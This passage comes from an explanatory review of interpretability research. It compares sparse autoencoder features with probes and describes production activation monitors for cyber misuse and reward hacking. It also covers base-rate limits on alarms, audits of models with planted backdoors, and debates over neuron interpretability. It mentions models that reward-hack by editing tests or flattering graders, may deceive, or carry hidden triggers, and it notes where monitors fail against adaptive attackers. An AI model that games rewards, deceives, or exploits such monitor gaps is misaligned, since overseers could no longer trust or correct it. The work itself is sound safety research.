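Features also did worse on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature that Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the test into French. It was not active on the French phrase. The label was accurate for the English examples behind it, but readers could not have told from it that the feature was limited to one language. A safety team that used a feature labelled "requests for malware" would run the same risk.

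In a small experiment, the researchers asked OpenAI's o1 to rank eight features by how relevant their labels were to the task, then dropped the ones that seemed irrelevant. For the living-room task, o1 ranked a feature about scientific equipment last. Pruning raised the AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 on that task and by 0.052 on another, but these gains were much smaller than the losses from switching to unfamiliar data. Removing irrelevant features can't make a relevant one respond to French.

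One result favours features. On the grammar task, a single feature seemed to be active on ungrammatical sentences, including many that the dataset labelled as correct. A vote among three language models contradicted about a quarter of the labels on 1,000 of the sentences. Where the vote and the label differed, the feature matched the vote much more often than logistic regression did. This makes sense because the dictionary had learned the feature without using the wrong labels. However, the two methods had about the same overall accuracy, and logistic regression could also reveal that labels were wrong.

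The dictionaries in these experiments came from 2024, and newer ones might do better. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs, from plain ReLU to Matryoshka, and found a slight trend toward better performance in newer designs, but it was not statistically significant.

### Reading one token or the whole text

Some earlier studies found that features do better. Anthropic researchers, for example, reported a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. The reason is that they took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues read only the last token. If a dangerous request comes early in a long prompt, its feature may no longer be active at the end.

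On 60 of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues also tried using each feature's highest activation across the prompt. The share of datasets on which features outperformed the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the features now drew on the whole prompt, while the baseline, a linear probe, still used only one token. When the researchers let the baseline use the whole prompt too, by learning how much weight to give each token, the features' share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of their apparent advantage had come from limiting the baseline to one token.

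*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) also found that features with the highest activation beat probes on raw activations. Its more useful finding is that probes can be improved with fewer resources. Adding a prompt about the task before reading the activations made ordinary probes considerably better, especially when there were few training examples or the test data were unfamiliar, the two conditions in which people had hoped features would help.

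In the podcast *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of Goodfire discuss why features sometimes do worse than classifiers on raw activations at tasks such as detecting hallucinations. Goodfire also has the best-known example of features doing better.

### Rakuten's filter for personal data

Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from users' Japanese and English messages before its AI agents processed them further. For privacy reasons, Goodfire couldn't train a detector on real messages, so it used ones written by language models. The detector then had to work on real messages that Goodfire had never seen, which varied more in format and length.

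Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system in which a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message alongside the larger model that answers the user. The system converts the small model's layer 12 activations into features, using a dictionary of 32,768 features that Goodfire trained on English and Japanese web text. A classifier then labels each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

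Goodfire compared this with three alternatives. The first used the same small model's raw activations with the type of classifier that worked best on them. The second was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give different tokens, and Goodfire tried several versions. The third was DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Goodfire finetuned for the task.

The main measure was recall, the share of personal details that a detector finds, because missing an address is worse than deleting something unnecessarily. All the methods learned from the same artificial data. On real messages, the features had better recall than either kind of probe, and the probes on raw activations lost the most recall between artificial and real data. But DeBERTa found as many details as the features when a detector had to mark exactly the right words, and more when marking half of the words was enough.

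The result therefore shows that features beat other probes, but not that they beat every simple method. Goodfire says that finetuning is better in some settings. It argues that a probe is easier to extend, since a company that already runs the small model can add a detector for passport numbers, for example, without changing the existing detectors. That is true, but it applies equally to probes that don't use features.

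Goodfire found its detector between 10 and 500 times cheaper than asking a large language model to find the personal data with similar accuracy. The models in the comparison ranged in price from GPT-5 Mini to Claude Opus 4.1. On its page for prospective customers, Goodfire gives the range as 15 to 500. Nearly all of this saving also comes from reading a small model's activations, with or without a dictionary. Reading them worked far better than asking the small model directly. Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 51% when Goodfire prompted it to find the personal data, compared with 96% for the features from its activations. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of detections that are correct.

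Goodfire was surprised that features outperformed simple probes, and suggests several reasons. The shift from artificial to real messages may be larger than the shifts in earlier tests. Its dictionary had only 8 features per number in the activation, compared with about 32 in most earlier work, so it may have suffered less from feature splitting. Its detector had to classify each token separately rather than the prompt as a whole. Much of the text was also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. In a test on artificial data in English only, the features had no advantage.

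Features probably also worked for Rakuten because a phone number is concrete and appears at particular tokens, and a dictionary trained on web pages is likely to have features for it. Harmful intent is more abstract and spread over a whole request. Smith and colleagues noticed the same pattern in the 113 datasets, where features did better on simple tasks for which the dictionary had one highly relevant feature. If this is right, Rakuten's success is weak evidence of how well features would detect deception or cyberattacks.

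Goodfire also tested training with wrong labels, and features generally worked better than simple probes, even in English. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kantamneni and colleagues, because the two studies used different kinds of errors. Goodfire mislabelled one type of personal data as another, such as an address as a name, so the training data still correctly showed which tokens were personal. Kantamneni and colleagues randomly flipped labels between "yes" and "no", which corrupts that information.

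Rakuten deployed the feature-based detector, and Goodfire calls this the first known case of a company using a sparse autoencoder to guard a language model. Nobody outside the two companies can repeat the decisive test, because it used Rakuten's private messages. An independent team could run a similar test by training on artificial data and testing on a public set of real text, with attention probes and a finetuned small model as baselines.

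### How a score for each token becomes one alarm

The activation monitors that companies now sell or run for harmful behaviour mostly do without a dictionary. In the simplest version, a linear probe computes a score for every token,

s = w · x + b

where x is the activation at that token, w the direction the probe has learned, and b a constant. Another function, the sigmoid, turns s into a number between 0 and 1, with a score of 0 becoming 0.5. The model has to compute x anyway, so the monitor adds very little work.

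A conversation can contain thousands of tokens, but the operator needs one decision about the whole conversation. Suppose two conversations have 1,000 tokens each, the probe gives ordinary tokens a score of −2, and a total score above 0 raises an alarm. The first conversation contains a harmful passage of ten tokens, each with a score of 4. The second is harmless, but one word gets a score of 3, perhaps "exploit" in "exploit the good weather".

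| How the monitor combines the scores | Document with a harmful passage | Harmless document with one stray word |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −1.94 | −2.00 |
| Highest single token | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Highest moving average (half new score, half previous average) | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Highest mean of any ten tokens in a row | 4.0 | −1.5 |

The mean misses the harmful passage, and the highest single token gives a false positive on the stray word. The moving average reduces the stray word's effect but doesn't fully remove it. Only the ten-token mean classifies both documents correctly, but a window that suits one kind of harm may be too long or too short for another.

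An attention probe instead learns from examples how much weight to give each token. It computes a second number for each token, turns these numbers into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the scores. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long inputs. The Google DeepMind team wanted probes that could be trained on short inputs and still work on long ones, because training on long inputs cost over ten times as much for similar results. One of its solutions, MultiMax, computes several sets of learned scores, takes the highest token score in each set, and adds them up. The probe the team eventually chose computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

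### Monitors in use

Kramár and colleagues built their probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from the very similar requests security engineers make. They tested the probes on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and every test set differed in some way from the training data. The best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when asked to judge the prompts, and they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

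Combining the probe with a language model worked best. The monitor passes prompts whose probe score is below a lower threshold, raises an alarm for those above an upper one, and sends only the prompts in between to the language model. Sending it about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since deployed such probes in public versions of Gemini. The researchers found that good performance across different kinds of input also required varied training data, and that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting.

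Reflection AI, which develops open models, has published a more elaborate monitor for its 501-billion-parameter model Beam. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier with about 350,000 parameters that keeps a running summary of the conversation and updates it at every token, so it can classify the same request as harmless or harmful depending on what came before. It does the same job as a linear probe and uses the same activations, but it is not linear.

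The training data are the more original part. Earlier work often gave a whole conversation a single label. If a user asks for malware and the model refuses, a monitor trained on such labels may treat the refusal as harmful too. Reflection's researchers had a language model split each conversation into chunks and label each one separately, producing over a million labelled chunks. The monitor's score can then rise during the request and fall during the refusal, so the refusal still reaches the user.

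Alfano and colleagues set their threshold so that the monitor would flag at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless conversations. The monitor then caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large model from Moonshot, caught 72.7% when it monitored the text. With one extra GPU, the monitor slowed Beam's output by 0.6% for 64 simultaneous users. The researchers replayed earlier attacks on Beam and estimated that the monitor would have cut their success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. That estimate counts an attack as blocked even if the alarm came only at the end of the reply, and the attackers had not faced this monitor.

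The paper calls one part of the classifier a "feature map", which could mislead readers who know the word "feature" from sparse autoencoders. This part is a layer that compresses the activations and learns from the harm labels along with the rest of the classifier. Nobody labels its outputs, and neither this layer nor Kramár and colleagues' probes use a dictionary.

Goodfire's recent monitors are also probes. The company published monitors for reward hacking in September 2026 and "inside-out" monitors in October. It reports that the inside-out monitors caught 93% of malicious hacking sessions on Kimi K3 and cost about $185 per million exchanges, compared with about $200,000 for the expensive alternative. A thousandfold difference is plausible if a probe replaces a large language model that reads every exchange. Because the saving comes from using probes, it isn't evidence for sparse autoencoders.

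The 93% isn't comparable with Reflection's similar figure, because one counts sessions and the other counts chunks of conversations, and they come from different models and test data. Catch rates also depend on the threshold. Any monitor can catch 100% of attacks by always raising an alarm, so a catch rate means little without the false alarm rate.

Unfamiliar data is an especially serious problem for detecting reward hacking. If all the cheating in the training examples consists of editing the tests that grade a program, a probe might learn to recognise test files instead of cheating. It would then raise false alarms when a model was supposed to edit the tests, and miss a model that cheated on a writing task by flattering the grader. A convincing evaluation has to exclude whole types of task and cheating from the training data, as DeepMind did with jailbreaks.

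### Rare misuse and false alarms

Even a very accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Assume that 100 sessions in a million are malicious, that a monitor catches 93% of these, and that it wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The last two rates would be excellent in most tests. The monitor catches 93 malicious sessions and flags about 1,000 harmless ones (0.1% of 999,900). Its precision is

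93 / (93 + 1,000) = 8.5%

so more than nine out of ten alarms are false. To make half of them correct, the operator would have to get the false-alarm rate down to about one in 10,800.

The same monitor would be far more precise if misbehaviour were more common. If 10,000 of the million sessions were malicious, it would catch 9,300 and wrongly flag 990, for a precision of about 90%. Reward hacking may be common in some training runs, so a monitor with these error rates could be very useful there, yet produce too many false alarms for a team looking for a few criminals among millions of users. An AUROC of 0.999 isn't enough to show that a monitor will be useful in a given setting, because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the harm is.

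Reflection's 5% limit would allow 50,000 false alarms in a million sessions. Its researchers chose difficult harmless conversations for the test, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, but an operator would need to measure it.

Alarms that are correct only 8.5% of the time don't justify banning users automatically, but they are good enough to decide which sessions to examine more closely. In the example, a slower and more expensive check would have to examine about 1,100 sessions instead of a million. If it confirms 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones, about 84 malicious and 50 harmless sessions remain, and precision rises to 63%. The real gain would be smaller if both checks tended to make the same mistakes, such as flagging the same security researchers.

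Features might help at this stage. A linear probe gives a reviewer a score but no reason for it, while a feature-based detector can list the features that contributed most. Goodfire says its first look at the Rakuten detector found these features very interpretable, but it hasn't published the analysis. Reviewers would need to check the features' labels before relying on them. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, one feature picked out Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, but its machine-written label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

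## Are learned features real, and are they needed at all?

A reviewer who reads a list of features to learn why a monitor raised an alarm assumes that those features correspond to something in the model. Training a dictionary doesn't guarantee this, because it only rewards rebuilding activations from a few features at a time. Two known faults can make the dictionary differ from the model. Splitting replaces a general feature, such as one for punctuation, with narrower ones, and absorption leaves a general feature inactive on some of the cases it should cover.

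Both faults vary with the size of the dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues compared dictionaries for the same story model. The feature for female words missed "Lily" in the larger dictionary but not in the smaller one, so the gap came from the dictionary and not from the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) cite several studies in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* in which the features also depended on training settings and on the random numbers at the start of training. They then ask whether the usual tests would detect a dictionary whose features were mostly wrong.

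### A test with known answers

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial data from known features, which were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They made each activation by adding up about 20 of these features, each with a random strength.

They trained four designs on this data: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Each dictionary had 3,200 features with about 20 active at a time, both matching the data. Developers working on a real model don't know either number.

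The researchers measured how well each dictionary rebuilt the activations by its explained variance,

1 − (mean squared error) / (mean squared distance of the activations from their average)

which is 0 for a dictionary that always returns the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. To see whether a dictionary had found a true feature, they looked for the dictionary direction closest to it and calculated the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A similarity above 0.8 allows an angle of up to 37 degrees, so this is a lenient standard.

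When all the true features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200, whereas TopK found 99.9% of them.

In more realistic data, some features were active in one example out of 16 and others in one out of 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, and the other three found only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

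A dictionary can explain so much variance with so few true features because, with these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity. Even a dictionary with no true features can do fairly well because it contains so many directions. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions typically accounts for about 12% of an activation's squared length, and the dictionary can combine 20 of them.

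TopK's success shows that this failure can be avoided. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's fixed limit on active features leaves training less room to find other solutions. BatchTopK, which was meant to improve on TopK, relaxes that limit.

Features may also be harder to recover from the artificial data than from real activations. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the other 19 interfere with the reading of any one feature by about 0.44 times a typical feature's strength. For 160 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the same calculation gives about 0.26. The true features in the artificial data were also independent of one another, whereas real concepts often form hierarchies, which Matryoshka autoencoders were designed to handle. The exact percentages therefore don't carry over to language models, but the test still shows that explained variance is poor evidence that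 an autoencoder has found the right features, especially rare ones.

### Dictionaries with random parts

The second experiment by Korznikov and colleagues used real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They compared ordinary dictionaries with three restricted kinds:

- **Frozen decoder:** each feature keeps the random direction it started with, and training only adjusts when it is active.
- **Frozen encoder:** each feature reads the activation along a random direction, and training only adjusts its threshold and what it adds to the rebuilt activation.
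- **Soft-frozen decoder:** training can adjust each feature's direction, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start.

If the usual tests measured whether a dictionary had learned the right features, these restrictions should have lowered the scores a great deal.

| Test | Restricted dictionaries | Ordinary dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well labels predict when features are active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
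| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The label score matters most to anyone who buys or browses a dictionary. The score of 0.90 is only slightly above the 0.87 for a dictionary with random parts, so it is not strong evidence that people can understand the features. A likely reason for the small gap is that similar passages produce similar activations, so the passages that score highest along almost any direction tend to have something in common that a person or a language model can label.

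However, none of the restricted dictionaries was fully random. Even when the decoder is frozen, the encoder learns when each feature should be active. The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a lot about directions. A feature with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another, useful direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions usually have a similarity of only about 0.02. The experiment shows that partly trained dictionaries score about as well as fully trained ones, which is stronger evidence against the tests than against the features. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the tests can't certify a dictionary, and they propose using the restricted versions as a check for future designs.

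People who work with dictionaries had already faced a similar criticism. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing a model's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction at a single layer removed most of the benefit of its training compute. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several dictionaries, which may do even more damage. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on a GPT-4 dictionary, basically agreed. He suggested also judging dictionaries by whether people can explain exactly when each feature is active. Nanda guessed that dictionaries could be useful despite their errors.

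This defence is reasonable if a feature is only a source of ideas. The question-mark feature in DeepMind's jailbreak data was useful because the team could then confirm from the data that only one dataset contained questions. It wouldn't have mattered if the model itself had no such feature. The defence is weaker when the label is the only evidence, such as when an auditor concludes that a model isn't deceptive because no feature labelled "deception" was active.

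### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons have a clear advantage over learned features because the model certainly computes them. Researchers gave up on neurons because they seemed impossible to interpret and because explanations seemed to need too many of them. Arora and colleagues found that explanations seemed to need so many neurons largely because of how researchers had measured this.

They looked for circuits, meaning small sets of components that account for a particular behaviour. Their main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher score than "is". Let m be the difference between these two scores. To test a circuit, the researchers replaced every component outside it with that component's average activation over many sentences and measured m again. They defined

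faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every component is at its average. Suppose m is 4 for the full model, 0 with nothing and 3.8 with only the circuit. Faithfulness is then 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse, averaging the circuit and leaving everything else alone. If m then falls to nearly 0, the circuit contains nearly everything that matters for the task.

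Earlier comparisons mistakenly treated the entries of the MLP's output as neurons. Each entry mixes contributions from all the neurons, and the entries are coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special meaning. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations and got circuits about 100 times smaller.

A better way of choosing neurons removed the remaining gap. The older method estimated each neuron's importance by gradually changing one sentence's activations into another's, which took ten backward passes and gave noisy results. The new method, RelP, replaces each nonlinear step in the model with a linear step that has the same output on that prompt, and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. Reaching those scores with a sparse autoencoder on the MLP's output took about the same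 number of features. The results were similar for two Gemma 2 models.

Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, and the test sentences followed four templates. Arora and colleagues also studied a task with an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found small groups of neurons that each handled a single step, such as getting from the city to its state. They could change the model's answer by steering these neurons. Anthropic researchers had previously studied this task with cross-layer transcoders, which take far more compute to set up.

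Using neurons also avoids the dictionary's error term, ε, in the MLPs. A circuit of features may depend on this term, which has no label, and Arora and colleagues allowed the dictionaries in their comparison to include it. But a small circuit of neurons may still be hard to interpret, since each of its 200 neurons might respond to several unrelated things.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata argues that most neurons don't do several unrelated jobs. His October 2026 essay starts with the most famous polysemantic neuron, which responds to cat faces and car fronts in the image model Inception v1. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape shared by both. If so, it has one job, and researchers thought it had two because they were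 looking for names of objects.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019, which first introduced researchers to superposition. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread into several dog neurons in the next. They took this to mean that the model was storing the car feature there so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. It was the only such circuit he ever saw, and as far as he knows, nobody has published a second.

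These examples helped persuade the field that it needed dictionaries, though few researchers still care how a small image model from the 2010s recognises cars. Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

He then trained versions that varied in size by a factor of 300. The smaller versions had broader neurons, such as a single neuron for all cars, while the larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car, whereas the superposition hypothesis suggests that a network short of neurons should pack unrelated concepts together. The experiment is the essay's strongest evidence because it tests a prediction instead of reinterpreting an old example.

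Cammarata explains messy neurons in language models as the result of "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts detecting things related to what it already detects as training goes on. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think the phrase and the letters were unrelated.

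### The 90% estimate

In many modern models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add its fixed list of numbers to the residual stream or subtract it. Cammarata treats these as two "poles" and describes each separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, his team estimated that about 90% of poles have a single main job, some with minor offshoots, and about 7% do two related things. The team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

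Cammarata points out that these percentages depend on several choices, including how far to look into a neuron's weak activations. One neuron's strongest activations are about the *Titanic*, while its weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines. Whether that is one job or several is partly subjective. Some apparent extra jobs were labelling errors. The labelling tool used only the text before a token, so it didn't detect that the *Titanic* neuron was often predicting the word "boat". Cammarata calls the estimate a rough indication and included a number mainly because early readers wanted one.

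The 90% figure also isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that OpenAI's earlier project counted as interpretable. The models and labelling tools were different, and one main role with related secondary ones is a looser standard. Counting a neuron's two poles separately also raises the figure, because a neuron with unrelated poles would look polysemantic if researchers considered them together.

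Even if the estimate is right, many neurons in a large model are still not understood. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles. If 3% of the poles are not understood, that is roughly 100,000, and the estimate is no reason to assume that they play no part in the behaviour an auditor worries about.

### Predicting what a neuron does

A month later, Cammarata's colleagues published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

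The researchers first tested how much weak activations matter. At each layer and token, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. They kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that someone trying to understand a neuron can mostly ignore its weak activations, which are the hardest to describe.

The researchers then traced the circuits around each neuron, meaning the earlier neurons that activated it and the later ones that used its output. They grouped similar circuits into "modes", each of which is one role the neuron plays. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

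Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each neuron. Another model used only the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. Even a vague description is enough to pass this test, and Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries did well on the same kind of test, so the 95% is weak evidence that neurons are special.

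Two further tests are harder to pass with a vague label. In one, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that their method could undo. A description that fitted the passages that activated the neuron most, but not its strength at each token, would have restored much less. In the other test, a model used the description to write new text, and some of it activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

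Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic (they have more than one meaning) and that the descriptions work best when a neuron is strongly active.

### What a neuron adds to the model

Anthropic's two neuron studies, published together in November 2026, distinguish what activates a neuron from what it adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Its automatic description, which is based on the text that activates it, doesn't include "John".

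They used the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which translates activations into words, to read what neurons add. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The "John" neuron would pass this test even though it responds to two things, so the result doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one thing.

Shone and Dunlap also addressed the two other objections that had turned researchers away from neurons. To check whether meanings change between layers, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Many neurons usually had to change before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so knowledge can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable.

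In the companion study, Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and their J-lens readings. This method needs no labelled examples, so the fairest comparison for detecting harmful text is with keyword or similarity search, and neurons generally beat both. Trained classifiers usually detected harmful text better than neurons did, but steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

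Neurons have another advantage in audits, because finetuning changes them without replacing them, so an auditor can compare each neuron before and after. A dictionary trained on the original model may fit the finetuned one badly, and a new dictionary would have different features. Shone and Dunlap made such comparisons on models in which researchers had planted hidden faults, including backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. Neurons helped an auditor find these behaviours. The comparisons also suggest that most of the unlearning methods the study tested, which are supposed to remove dangerous knowledge of cybersecurity, hide it instead.

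These audits differ from an outside assessment of a commercial model. The auditor could compare the finetuned model with a clean original, which an outside assessor may not have. Researchers had also deliberately introduced the faults, and the studies used open models, which are much smaller than the strongest commercial ones.

### How many neurons a token needs

The 92.2% figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models and the other 17 were dense, meaning every neuron is available for every token. The study fixed the rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than fixing the number of neurons, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

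Larger dense models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token still rose in every dense family.

| Model family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
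| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's 7.8% figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also excludes the model's shared expert, which runs on every token alongside the experts that the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues didn't remove any of the shared expert's neurons, so counting them, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient and needs 12%.

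The router may also make neurons look cleaner than they are. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, a neuron there can be active on little else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from how the tokens were grouped. This may not apply to the model Goodfire tested, in which the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, and inneratom-ai hasn't yet tested that model.

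The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons per token is about 4,600 per layer. Google's dictionaries for that model have at most about 150 features active at a time. The comparison is not exact, because replacing activations with a dictionary's reconstruction also raises the loss, by a different amount. But dictionaries still offer a much shorter list to someone who wants to know everything a layer is doing at one token.

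This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons, because they counted the neurons that determine the choice between "is" and "are", while inneratom-ai counted all those needed to predict ordinary text almost as well as before. An investigator with a specific question can therefore work with few neurons, but someone browsing for anything suspicious has to examine the full set.

### Which texts the researchers tested

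All these averages come from particular collections of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and proposes harder ones, including jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, patterns the model has to learn within the prompt, and "glitch tokens", which make models behave strangely. Interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate problems they haven't seen, so an explanation that works only on familiar text would not serve much of that purpose. testingthewaters also suggests comparing explanations with a simple baseline, which is how well someone can predict the model's behaviour just by reading the prompt.

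Average loss is especially insensitive to rare failures. Suppose a model needs some of its weak activations only when it decides whether to deceive someone, which affects one token in 100,000. Removing those activations could change every such decision but barely change the average loss. A safety team could rely on the finding that weak activations hardly matter only if it also held when tested on the specific behaviour they care about.

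### What the sceptics say

Cammarata's essay attracted a lot of attention, including from OpenAI's Sam Altman during the talks with Goodfire that The Information reported. Several researchers thought the excitement was excessive. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

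Potts was responding to an essay that calls itself a working hypothesis, and all three commented before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements. Potts's objection is weaker now, at least against the claim that people can describe neurons. Hilton's is harder to answer. His 0.01% doesn't conflict with Cammarata's 90%, because describing a neuron falls far short of explaining a model. Someone could know what every word in a legal contract means and still not know what the contract requires. Cammarata accepts part of this and told MIT Technology Review that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

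Nanda's view also makes sense, given that his team had already changed direction. If the aim is to detect a known behaviour, a probe works whether or not neurons are readable. Readable neurons matter more to people who still hope to explain much of what a model does.

### Three claims that people confuse

Participants in this debate often conflate three claims: that people can describe neurons, that superposition is false, and that dictionaries are useless. The evidence for each is very different.

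The claim that people can describe neurons has the best support. Several teams found evidence for it in different models with different methods, and some tests changed the model instead of only matching labels to text. It holds mainly for strong activations on ordinary text. The share of neurons it covers is uncertain, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models probably use something like superposition in the residual stream but not among their MLP neurons. She reasons that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that saving space matters much more in the residual stream. She also cites a Goodfire method for breaking up a model's weights, which found fewer working parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

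The sizes of real models support this distinction. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, and each neuron writes in its own direction to a stream with only 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 of those directions can be perpendicular to one another. If the neurons mostly stand for different concepts, those concepts have to share dimensions in the stream. Some of the overlap will be between related concepts, such as a politician and their party, but clean neurons still make superposition in the stream more likely. Cammarata's evidence is against the narrower claim that individual neurons are arbitrary mixtures.

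Dictionaries may still be useful. But Cammarata reports that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons, according to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026). This is a serious problem for dictionaries of MLP activations, since anyone can get the neurons without training anything. J Bostock, replying to Africa, notes that researchers could trace circuits in the original network without first training transcoders.

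But most of the dictionaries that companies have built are for the residual stream, which also contains information that attention has moved from other tokens. No list of neurons covers that information directly. A dictionary of the stream might combine the contributions of thousands of neurons into a few dozen useful features. Given Korznikov and colleagues' results, the dictionary's developers can't show this with the usual scores. They would have to show that people with the dictionary find or predict something that people with the model's neurons, a J-lens and the same amount of time do not.

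## What have these tools found in scientific models?

Models trained on DNA, proteins or medical data are a promising place to look for such a finding, because the simpler methods lose some of their advantages there. People can prompt a language model for the behaviour they want, but Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* (February 2025) points out that a DNA model "only speaks nucleotide". A researcher can give it the start of a gene to continue, but can't describe the gene they want. A Jacobian lens could return little more than the four letters of DNA.

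Probes need labelled examples, and biologists have labels only for what they already know. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that by 2025 one standard database listed only about 350 motifs, short patterns that give part of a protein its function. Tools trained on such lists miss the motifs that the lists leave out. Training a dictionary requires no labels, so it might have a feature for a pattern that nobody has named.

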